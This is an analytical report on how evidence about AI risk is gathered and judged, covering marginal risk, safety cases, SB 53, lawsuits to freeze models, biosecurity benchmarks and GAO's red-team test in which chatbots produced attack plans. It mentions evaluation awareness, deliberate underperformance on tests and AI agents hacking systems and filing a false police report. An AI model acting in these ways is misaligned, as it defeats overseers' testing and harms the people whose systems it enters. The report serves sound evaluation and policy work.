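Some researchers think governments should see evidence of marginal risk, the risk a model adds, before they restrict an AI model. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out how to assess it. An assessor identifies the threat, then asks how large the risk was before the model, how good the existing defences are, how much risk the evidence shows the model adds, how easily defenders could adapt, and which assumptions the answer rests on. They applied this method to openly released models and found that existing research was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk.

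Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan take the argument further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They worry that drastic restrictions aimed at speculative dangers would concentrate power in a few companies and leave society less resilient. They prefer measures that reduce uncertainty or help society absorb shocks, since these are useful under many views of the future. In *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue that policy should both draw on evidence and produce more of it, for example by making companies disclose more about their safety practices and by protecting outside researchers who test models.

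Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) think a high bar for evidence favours delay. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* they point to the tobacco industry, which spent decades calling for more research while people died from smoking. AI companies control much of the access and information researchers need, so a lack of evidence may mean only that outsiders could not look for it. Casper and his co-authors propose 15 measures to help governments obtain evidence, including incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

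The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both want companies to disclose more, and they differ mainly over what governments should do while the evidence is missing. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", because governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bommasani, Kapoor and Casper all belonged to the group that wrote Bengio's report.

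Asking for evidence of marginal risk, the risk a model adds, is right in principle, because restricting a model that adds none can't prevent any harm. But the measured risk depends on what assessors compare the model with. Suppose ten models are released in turn, each making an attack 5% more likely than the one before. Every developer could truthfully say that its release added little, yet the attack would be 63% more likely than before the ten releases. Comparing each model with the tools available before AI would show the increase. Comparing a model with its latest rival is still useful for narrower decisions, such as whether withholding that one model would achieve anything.

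The action threshold also makes the dilemma less severe, because governments don't have to choose one standard of evidence for every policy. They can reasonably require incident reports when the evidence is slight, but demand much more evidence before they stop an industry from developing new products.

### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is too thin to settle a question, the outcome depends on who has to prove their case. An American drug company must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. With asbestos, the burden of proof fell on the regulator. The US Environmental Protection Agency spent ten years gathering evidence before it banned most asbestos products in 1989. Although nobody involved seriously doubted that asbestos could kill, a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban two years later, largely because the agency had not shown that milder measures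 would be inadequate.

If critics of AI carry the whole burden of proof, they have to prove a danger using models and records that they often can't see. Shifting the burden to developers can mean asking them to prove that a model will never help anyone do harm, which no finite number of tests can show. It is fairer to require developers either to rule out a specific capability to a stated level of confidence or to act as though the model has it.

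Several companies have done roughly this for biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that the companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 after testing failed to rule out meaningful help to novices. Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, saying it had not determined whether the model had crossed its danger threshold. OpenAI took the same precaution with ChatGPT agent in July, also without definitive evidence. The companies acted because their tests no longer provided enough reassurance, and because the burden of extra filters and security was small compared with the possible harm, even if they sometimes frustrated legitimate biologists. Their decisions therefore don't show that the models help novices build weapons.

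Much of this burden is still voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord in September 2026 that asks companies to commission outside safety checks but sets no mandatory timeline or penalty, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

### Safety cases

Developers who accept the burden of proof can try to meet it with a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. British law already requires safety cases for offshore oil platforms. The argument starts from one main claim, such as "releasing this model will not enable a novice to make a dangerous pathogen". Developers then break this claim into smaller ones and attach evidence to each, so that critics can see what the conclusion depends on.

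Joshua Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, describe four arguments that a developer could make:

- The system is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- It might be able to, but control measures would stop it.
- It could get past the controls, but it can be trusted not to do harm.
- Credible AI advisers judge it to be safe, in cases where people can no longer judge for themselves.

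An argument from inability is the easiest to test, but it stops working as models improve. Developers then have to rely on safeguards or on the model's propensities, which are harder to establish.

A safety case can sound stronger than it is. If the conclusion needs three claims to be true and an assessor is 99% sure of each, there is up to a 3% chance that at least one is false. A false claim wouldn't necessarily lead to a catastrophe, but the argument would no longer give any reason to expect safety. A 3% chance of losing that assurance is large when the possible losses are as high as $10 trillion.

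The people who write a safety case may also be trying to confirm what they already believe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that it was full of errors and had missed the main dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft that had flown for thirty years must be safe. An AI developer with a product to launch has at least as much reason to assume its product is safe, so somebody outside the company should look for flaws in the safety case, ideally with official powers to inspect the evidence.

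### What the law counts as catastrophic

Laws on advanced AI set thresholds far below the collapse of civilization. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets numerical thresholds for harm. The European Union's AI Act gives no numbers, and its accompanying code of practice leaves developers to define acceptable risk.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
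| Legal term | Catastrophic risk | Systemic risk |
| Size of harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | No fixed number; significant effects on the EU market, or on health, safety, security, rights or society, that can spread at scale |
| Main dangers | Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks or certain serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; a model evading its developer's or user's control | The same classes of weapon; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
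| What developers must do | Large developers publish and follow a plan for managing the risk | Developers that sign the code set criteria for acceptable risk, with a safety margin, and proceed only if the model meets them |

The World Health Organization estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. That is 300,000 times SB 53's threshold of 50 people, and civilization did not collapse. The law's financial threshold of $1 billion is even lower relative to collapse, since the United States had 27 weather and climate disasters in 2024 that each cost at least that much.

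Low thresholds make sense in a law meant to prevent disasters, because a government wants to hear about problems long before they threaten a whole society. But they also mean that a company could report a "catastrophic risk" under SB 53 without providing any evidence about collapse. SB 53 covers only "foreseeable and material" risks but does not say how probable a risk must be, so the standard of proof remains largely a matter of judgement.

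SB 53 settles part of the argument about marginal risk. It excludes harm from information that is already publicly accessible in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose AI model the law covers. A developer therefore can't claim this exclusion merely by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same answer.

### The lawsuit to freeze new models

On 12 November 2026, the non-profits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. The groups want an order that bars the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than the best they had on the day of filing, and from letting AI autonomously run research into more capable systems, EconoTimes reports.

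The advocacy groups sued the AI companies under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows courts to stop unlawful or unfair business practices. They allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of property such as computer systems, according to the Associated Press report *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). These allegations resemble California's definition of a nuisance, which includes anything that harms health or obstructs the free use of property.

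Some of the evidence concerns what AI agents have done. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes an attempt to hack a university's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The rest is mostly statements by AI companies and their leaders. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that the harm from an AI catastrophe might be too large for the entire insurance industry to underwrite.

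These statements are weaker evidence than they look. Companies selling shares list almost every serious danger, because investors can sue them over the ones they leave out. Anthropic would therefore probably have included its warning whether or not its managers thought a catastrophe was likely. Altman spoke years before today's models existed, and Amodei's phrase could cover many outcomes short of collapse. The incidents are better evidence, but mainly for the claim that agents interfere with other people's computers.

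A court would first ask whether the groups are entitled to sue. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's supreme court held that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending resources, other than on the lawsuit itself, to counter a practice that threatens its mission. This explains why Irreplaceable says it diverted resources from other work to deal with AI risks.

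In an earlier case, summarised in Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), an AI safety advocate sued to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company adopted safety measures. The plaintiff alleged harm to the whole state's economy, culture and safety. A federal judge found that the plaintiff lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case, but let the plaintiff amend most of the claims. Federal courts require an injury that affects the plaintiff personally, so it can be harder to sue over a danger to everyone than over a small personal loss.

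If the case goes to trial, the groups will have to prove their facts by the usual civil standard, which is more likely than not. They would need to prove facts that make the companies' conduct unlawful or unfair, not that extinction is more likely than not. A present danger might be enough. California courts have used several tests of unfairness, one of which weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness.

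The groups could also ask for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues. The judge would weigh their chance of winning and the harm each side would suffer in the meantime, and a strong showing on one can make up for a weaker one on the other. This is close to the reasoning behind the action threshold, except that the judge can't grant the order if the groups have no chance of winning under the law, however large the potential loss.

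The freeze will be the hardest part to justify. In the newsletter analysis *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) considers the evidence of safety problems substantial but the case for this order much weaker. The headline of Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* indicates that lawyers were already sceptical in September about suing to prevent an AI catastrophe. A judge who accepted everything the groups say about the break-ins could order the companies to contain their agents better, which would address that harm more directly than a freeze would. A freeze would also leave every other developer free to continue, so it could remove less of the risk. And the court would need a way to decide whether a new system was "more capable" than an old one if it did better at some tasks and worse at others.

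Five days after the groups filed their case, Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that the state's attorney general had sued OpenAI, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public. An attorney general can bring nuisance and unfair competition claims without having lost money. The deception claim may also be easier to prove, since a court can compare what OpenAI said about safety with what it knew, without estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

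## Testing a model on its own, and what it takes to rule a capability out

Before developers can say that a model can't help with a dangerous task, testers have to give it a fair chance to succeed. The cheapest way is to test the model alone, without human volunteers. In biology, models at first scored below experts on these tests but later overtook them, so testers had to build harder ones.

### How a biology benchmark works

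A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring the answers. Specialists usually write the tasks. For example, OpenAI had 173 scientists write LifeSciBench, a set of research problems, 79% of which need several steps of reasoning or decision-making. Carro and colleagues list what a reader needs to know about any such test, including the exact version of the model, the tools and budget it had, who or what graded the answers, and the people or systems testers compared it with. Changing any of these can change the score.

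The best-known example is the test introduced in *Virology Capabilities Test (VCT)* (Jasper Götting, Pedro Medeiros and colleagues, 2025). SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, built it to measure practical knowledge of virology. Its 322 questions are about laboratory work, such as why an experiment might have failed. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it selects all the correct ones and no others. Virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions from their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 44% and beat 94% of the virologists.

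The question format explains much of why the experts averaged only 22%. If every question had five statements and an expert judged each one correctly 74% of the time, the expert would get all five right only 22% of the time, because 0.74⁵ is about 0.22. On the same assumption, a model that scored 61% would be right about 91% of individual statements. The model would still clearly know more than the expert, but the gap would be 17 percentage points instead of 39.

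Refusals also distort scores. On two of SecureBio's other benchmarks, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions. Suppose a model refuses 60 questions out of 100 and gets 30 of the other 40 right. It scores 30% if refusals count as wrong answers and 75% if testers leave them out, as SecureBio does. The 75% score is the better guide to what the model knows, unless it refused the hardest questions, but the 30% score is closer to what an ordinary user would get.

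When models still did worse than experts, their scores helped rule out danger. If a project needs an expert's ability to work out what went wrong in an experiment, a model without that ability can't supply it. But the argument was incomplete even then, because a model that did worse than experts might still have known far more than a novice.

If a model scores higher than the experts, that removes one reason for thinking it is safe, but it doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. Answering written questions is only part of making a virus, and a novice might be unable to follow the answers in a laboratory.

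### What replaced the tests that models outgrew

By 2026, comparisons with experts could no longer support a claim that a leading model knew less than a virologist. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the OpenAI model outscored every human expert on every one of SecureBio's knowledge benchmarks, as earlier OpenAI models had. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the VCT against an expert baseline of 21.6%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Testers call a benchmark saturated when scores are so high that it no longer separates one model from another. At 61%, the VCT can still rank models.

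OpenAI's own tests changed because the company had a different capability to rule out. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" biological capability if it could meaningfully help novices create known threats. It has "Critical" capability if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process without human involvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document it published with the model, has separate evaluations for the two levels. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High, so it still had to rule out Critical capability, which a quiz about known viruses does little to test for.

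Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, picks out four new exercises:

| Exercise | What the model had to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bio-Probe | Estimate how likely an experiment was to support a hypothesis, using 21 results that seven academics had not yet made public | So few results that luck matters a lot |
| EUREKA-Bench | Invent and program new methods for predicting biological data, such as how stable a protein is | Somebody has to judge how novel a method is |
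| Lab automation, by Sequitur Research | Plan and run several weeks of simulated laboratory work on three harmless organisms, with no guidance after the start | The simulated laboratory was advanced and well equipped, unlike most real ones |
| Threat ideation | Respond to two pandemic experts who were looking for sensitive information about known and new threats | Only two experts, who used short and open-ended prompts |

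The two experts used a version of the model without safeguards and found it weak at this task, as it struggled to combine known ideas into new threats. That is some evidence against a Critical rating, but the experts were imitating someone without specialist knowledge at the start of a search. A skilled biologist who spent months guiding the model might get much further.

Bio-Probe's small number of questions limits what it can show. If each of its 21 results came from a yes-or-no question, a person tossing a coin would get at least 14 right about 9% of the time. The lab automation exercise has a more basic problem, because OpenAI had no threshold for a worrying result, so a model can't pass or fail it. Researchers can still learn something about the model from the exercise.

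In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the card's scores as slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra's on the High tests and slightly higher on the Critical ones. He doubted the new models deserved a Critical rating but was not confident that they didn't.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested whether coding agents can build biological AI tools themselves, rather than what a model knows about biology (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026, *ReproBAIT*). One such tool, ProteinMPNN, proposes sequences of amino acids that should fold into a chosen protein shape. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black explain why this matters in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*. Biosecurity researchers at first expected chatbots to help novices and specialised tools to help experts. A coding agent that can modify or rebuild a specialised tool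 could get round its safeguards.

In ReproBAIT, an agent works on an isolated computer without internet access. It receives training data, a fixed amount of time and computing power, and a description of the tool it must reproduce, whose detail varies between runs. The agent then has to design, program and train its own version, and testers measure how well that version performs, for example on data it has not seen. Muthupandiyan and colleagues used ProteinMPNN and part of RFdiffusion3, a tool that generates new protein structures, as well as a molecular design tool whose code is not public. Leading agents did well on some tasks, but none clearly reproduced the most complex tool.

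SecureBio ran ReproBAIT on a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards and reported scores from 77.9% to 106.6% across tasks. A score above 100% means the model's version outperformed the published tool. If these tasks included the most complex tool, they overturned the finding that no agent could clearly reproduce it about a month after that finding was reported. Muthupandiyan and colleagues concluded that developers should be more careful about what they publish, since somebody could use a detailed description to rebuild a tool that its makers share only with approved users. Using a rebuilt design tool to make a pathogen would still take much more work.

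### How much twenty failures prove

A model that fails a dangerous task 20 times out of 20 may still be able to do it. One that succeeds 10% of the time would fail 20 times in a row about 12% of the time, so the result doesn't rule out that success rate.

The same reasoning gives a general limit. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject a value of p if it would make the observed result less than 5% likely. The highest value they can't reject is therefore the one for which

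(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

After 20 straight failures, testers can say with 95% confidence only that the model succeeds less than about one time in seven. The rule of three approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of attempts. For 20 attempts it gives 15%, and the exact answer is 14%.

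Whether that is reassuring depends on how many attempts an attacker could make. If a model has a 1% chance of success per attempt and an attacker makes 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. The table shows how many failures testers would need to see before they could conclude much about an attacker with 1,000 attempts.

| Failures in a row | Highest success rate not ruled out | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts at that rate |
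|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 3% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 1% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3% |

To bring the last column down to 5%, testers need about 58 times as many failed trials as the attacker has attempts, or about 58,000 for an attacker with 1,000 attempts. No laboratory is likely to run that many trials of a task that takes a model several hours, so repeating the test is seldom enough to rule out a rare success.

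Three things can make the position better than the table suggests. One is that some attempts are slow and hard to check. A program can check thousands of attempts to break into a computer, but an attempt to grow a virus takes weeks and materials, and the person may not know whether it worked. A 1% success rate is therefore much more worrying for breaking into computers than for growing a virus.

Attempts may also be far from independent. Suppose a model can never do half of the tasks in some category and succeeds 2% of the time on the other half. Its average is 1%, but 1,000 attempts at one randomly chosen task would produce a success only about half the time, because every attempt at an impossible task fails for the same reason. This dependence also weakens the test, since twenty failures at one task provide much less evidence about the other tasks than about that one.

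Finally, testers can record how far the model got. If a task has ten stages and the model fails at the first one in all 20 attempts, it is probably a long way from success. If it usually reaches the ninth but never finishes, a slightly better model or a little human help might be enough. Both results are scored as 0 out of 20, so readers can't tell them apart if a report gives only the final score.

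### Why a capable model can fail

The calculation above assumes that the testers gave the model a fair chance. Often they didn't, and then running more attempts just repeats the mistake.

Weak elicitation is the most common worry, and a test unrelated to weapons shows how much it can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games in which an AI agent has to work out the rules and goals without instructions. According to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup. The same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI software that preserved its hidden reasoning from one call to the next. Someone who saw only the standard result might have concluded that more than a third of the benchmark was beyond the model's ability.

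Outside testers rarely have long to look for improvements of this size. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered its final report 18 days later. OpenAI's suggestions for getting the best performance from the model helped, but people who want to misuse a model can keep experimenting for as long as it is available.

Testers may also withhold tools that a real user would have. ReproBAIT agents have no internet access, which stops them from downloading the tool they are asked to build and makes the test a better measure of whether they can build it. But a failure on ReproBAIT doesn't show that an agent with a search engine would fail.

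Safeguards can hide a capability completely. SecureBio tests whether an agent can get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Every version of GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's full safeguards refused all the requests, so testing only those versions would have given the model a score of zero for ability. The version without safeguards scored 69.8%. The refusals show that the safeguards worked in this test, not that the model lacks the ability, which matters if someone steals the model or finds a way around the safeguards.

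Testing too few skills causes a different kind of error, because a model's abilities are uneven even within one science. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the VCT and modestly higher on a test about human pathogens, but lower on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. Testers who had used only the last two tests would have reported a decline. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that, in the company's tests of the model's behaviour, an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

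The hardest problem to fix is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test might answer more cautiously than usual or put in less effort. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models had become more likely to tell tests from real use and warned that developers could miss dangerous capabilities as a result. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and Mowshowitz cited this as a reason for caution about the biology scores.

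Testers often look for evaluation awareness in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This can show that the model recognised a test, but finding no mention of one proves little, since the model may have recognised it without writing so. A better check is to run the same task in a realistic form and an obviously artificial one. If the scores differ, recognition is one possible reason, and the higher score is the safer estimate of what the model can do. Matching scores give some reassurance, unless the model recognised both versions as tests.

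A model could also underperform deliberately, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do this undetected when testers told it to.

A control helps with several of these problems. Before testers conclude that a model can't do a task, they can give an expert, or a model already known to be capable, the same tools and time. If that expert or model also fails, the setup may be at fault. Chemists similarly check a test by running it on a sample known to contain the substance they are looking for.

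### Why a high score can mislead

False alarms matter too, because they can lead a company to restrict a useful model, and repeated false alarms make people ignore real ones.

The simplest cause is that the model has seen the answers. Models learn from a large part of the public internet, which may include a benchmark's questions or the code of a tool that testers ask them to rebuild. Muthupandiyan and colleagues checked for this and found moderate evidence consistent with memorisation, which varied by agent. A high ReproBAIT score may therefore partly reflect memory. That makes it weaker evidence that an agent could rebuild a tool whose code has never been public, although an attacker who wanted the published tool wouldn't care how the agent produced it.

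To reduce this problem, Bio-Probe uses unpublished results, which a model can't have read. SecureBio also wrote a second version of the VCT that is harder to pass through shortcuts, such as picking up clues from the wording. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions, so shortcuts probably don't explain much of its lead over the experts.

Lenient grading can give useless answers a high score. If a grader gives one mark for each correct step in a ten-step laboratory procedure, a model that gets nine right scores 90%, even though the experiment fails if the missed step was essential. The risk grows when another AI model does the grading. Carro and colleagues recommend a grader from a different family of models, since models tend to give higher marks to answers like their own.

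Even accurate scores for original answers can mislead if the test is too different from the real task. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* says that many benchmarks use charts and images chosen for scientific papers, while people in laboratories deal with failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting results. OpenAI therefore built BioBasicsBench, which has 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. These tasks are closer to laboratory work than a quiz is, but the agent only interprets the data, and somebody else has to do the experiment.

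Testers have to check for memorised answers and refusals separately, because the two errors don't cancel out. If a model has memorised the answers to half the questions and refused to answer the rest, we can learn almost nothing from its middling score.

### How quickly a "cannot" expires

When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, every leading model it tested scored below 1%. By early September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% with OpenAI's own software. The March scores were good evidence that AI systems couldn't work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, but that conclusion was wrong within six months.

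Tasks with many stages are especially likely to produce jumps like this. Suppose a model has to complete ten stages without a mistake. If it succeeds at each stage 50% of the time, it completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts, and a test with 20 attempts will almost certainly record no successes. At 80% per stage it completes the task 11% of the time, and at 95% it does so 60% of the time. Steady improvement on each stage can therefore look like no progress followed by a sudden breakthrough, unless testers record the results for each stage.

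Negative results in biology have also become outdated. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed conversations from a 2025 trial by the research group Active Site and found that the models had often given the novices wrong advice. On some of the same questions, models from 2026 gave the right advice. The trial's result applies to the models of mid-2025, so it is outdated as evidence about AI in general.

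A finding that a model lacks a capability can also become outdated without a new model. The software that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 didn't change the model, and anyone could build better tools for an old model years after its developer tested it. This matters most for open-weight models, which their developers can't withdraw. These models are 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones, according to the Singapore Consensus by Bengio and colleagues. If a closed model gains a dangerous capability, an assessor should expect open-weight models to gain it after about that long.

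Even a new version of the same model can need a new test. With OpenAI's biological filters switched off, the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested refused only 2.1% of requests in SecureBio's test about DNA orders. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. The update changed how often the model refused, not what it was able to do, but it came within weeks and under the same product name.

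### A checklist for a credible "cannot"

An assessor who reads that a model is unable to do something dangerous can look for the following:

1. The report names the exact version that testers used, and says how it differs from the one on sale.
2. The failed task is one that an attacker would really need. If there is an easy way round it, the failure provides little protection.
3. The testers removed the safeguards, or at least counted refusals separately from wrong answers.
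4. The model had tools, time and money comparable to a serious attacker's. Its scores had also stopped rising by the time the testers gave up trying to improve them.
5. An expert or a more capable system succeeded with the same setup.
6. The report gives the number of attempts and the highest success rate they leave open, and compares this with how often an attacker could try.
7. It shows how far the model got, stage by stage, on several different versions of the task.
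8. Testers compared realistic and artificial versions to look for signs of evaluation awareness.
9. The claim has an expiry date, and the developer promises to repeat the test sooner if the model or the tools available for it improve.

A claim that met this standard would be much narrower than "the model cannot help make a biological weapon". It might read: "In November 2026, this version, with its safeguards removed and with internet access, failed all 300 attempts at a task that experts completed with the same tools. It never got past the third of ten stages. We are 95% confident that its success rate on this task was below 1% per attempt, and we will test it again by February." The details are invented, but another tester could check each part of the claim.

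## Reading red-team results and recorded misuse

Testers may need hundreds of failures before they can rule out a capability, but one success is enough to show that a safeguard can fail. If a chatbot gives a tester instructions for making a bomb, its safeguards have failed, but the instructions might be wrong, easy to find with a search engine, or missing a step that only an experienced person would know about.

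Chatbots write wrong instructions as fluently as right ones, and most testers can't tell the difference. Novices in Active Site's laboratory trial, for example, often got bad advice from the models they used. Even someone with correct and complete instructions needs materials, money, practical skill and enough time to work without attracting attention. So an alarming answer is strong evidence about a model's safeguards but much weaker evidence about the danger to the public.

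### How a comparison changed RAND's result

In October 2023, RAND researchers published early findings from a study in which people played terrorists planning a biological attack. Chatbots discussed which diseases might kill the most people and suggested a cover story for obtaining a dangerous organism. News reports warned that AI could help plan bioweapon attacks, but the researchers had so far shown only that chatbots would discuss such attacks.

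Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest published the full results three months later, in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024). The main comparison involved twelve small teams working on four scenarios. Some teams had only the internet, while the others also had one of two chatbots. Each person could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Experts then scored every plan for how likely it was to work, both biologically and as an operation.

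The experts found serious flaws in both groups' plans, and the groups' scores did not differ by a statistically significant amount. The researchers concluded that the chatbots of the time had not measurably changed the risk of such an attack. They thought the alarming answers mostly matched information already online. The chatbots had still given the answers described in the October findings, but those answers had not made the plans noticeably better.

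The study was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. A comparison of four teams without a chatbot and eight with one has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the chatbot improves the average score by nearly two standard deviations, which is about as large as the difference in average height between men and women. The result is also outdated, because the chatbots were from 2023 and later models have far more virology knowledge.

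### GAO's covert test

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's watchdog, released *Artificial Intelligence* on 18 November 2026, after Senator Maggie Hassan asked it how people could misuse commercial AI. The report describes a test of four of the most widely used chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The test took place in the spring, without the companies' knowledge.

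In a test described in ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), investigators randomly assigned each of four AI platforms to one of two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties or an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. All four produced attack plans in less than 12 hours. Each plan included a method and a location, and three suggested when to attack.

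Five questions help to show how much evidence a test like this provides:

| Question | Why it matters | GAO's test |
|---|---|---|
| How many times did testers run it? | One success can't show how often the safeguards fail | Once per platform |
| What did they compare the result with? | The same people might have done as well without AI | GAO's summary describes no group that used only the internet |
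| Who judged the output? | A convincing plan can be wrong | A bomb squad commander and other experts, plus site visits by the investigators |
| Did the judges know where the output came from? | People who expect a dangerous plan may overlook its flaws | GAO's summary mentions no blind judging |
| Can anyone repeat the test? | Outsiders need to check for mistakes, and to see whether newer models do better | Not exactly, because GAO withheld the prompts and didn't say which platform produced which plan |

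If the chance of success in each test had been below 47%, four successes in four attempts would have happened less than 5% of the time. So if we treat the four tests as alike, we can be fairly confident that investigators like GAO's would have succeeded at least about half the time in spring 2026. For any single platform, though, one success rules out only a success rate below 5%. That is too little to rank the platforms, and comparing them would be unfair anyway because they were tested on different scenarios. Anthropic objected to comparing the models, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

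According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), GAO had also decided in advance to end a test as soon as a platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without it. That is a sensible way to find out whether the safeguards can fail, but it makes the test less useful for estimating how often they fail, because the investigators stopped at the first failure.

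### What GAO's checks found

GAO did more than most red teams to check whether the answers were right. Its investigators consulted the bomb squad commander and a director at an association of electric companies. Brinsa reports that they visited suggested locations and photographed suggested materials, but did not build a device and could not verify every step. Kevin Walsh, who directs information technology and cybersecurity audits at GAO, said the experts had confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect.

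*Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that the investigators also found mistakes. One plan put roads in the wrong place, and high walls at another site would have made the targets difficult to see. These errors matter less than they might seem to, because an attacker who visited the site would notice them. A novice would find it much harder to spot a mistake in the design of the explosive. Asking whether an attacker could find and correct the errors is therefore more useful than counting them.

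GAO used "viable" to mean that a person could probably carry out the plan with the information provided. The attack's success would still depend on traffic, weather and the police. Readers of a headline about "viable terror plans" can easily conclude that experts expected the attacks to succeed, which is more than GAO claimed.

GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but says the chatbots added speed by turning it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. This claim about uplift is plausible, since chatbots are good at collecting scattered facts. But GAO's summary gives no measured time for people who planned the same attacks with a search engine, so we don't know how much of the time saved was due to AI. The investigators' skills may also have helped, and GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

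GAO could have tested its claim about speed by giving a second group of investigators the same scenarios but only a search engine. Experts could then have scored both groups' plans without knowing which group had used a chatbot. Randomized trials use the same approach with many more people.

### How the companies replied

OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and judged that three, or less than 1%, fell short of its current policy, according to Brinsa. One of the companies, which Walsh didn't name, told GAO that about a third of its model's responses to more than 300 prompts were harmless answers, a third were refusals and a third steered the investigators towards something less harmful.

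The companies counted responses, while GAO judged what its investigators had at the end, so these figures are consistent with GAO's finding. Someone planning an attack may need only three bad answers, and answers that seem harmless one at a time could be useful together. To know whether its safeguards work, a company should therefore measure both how often the model gives a bad answer and how often a whole conversation ends with a usable plan.

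Safeguards can also trigger too late to prevent misuse. GAO's prompts triggered some safeguard on every platform, such as a refusal or a suspended account. Brinsa reports that one company suspended the investigators' account after testing had finished, and two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day. GAO could not tell whether the deletions were deliberate, but the investigators already had the plans by then.

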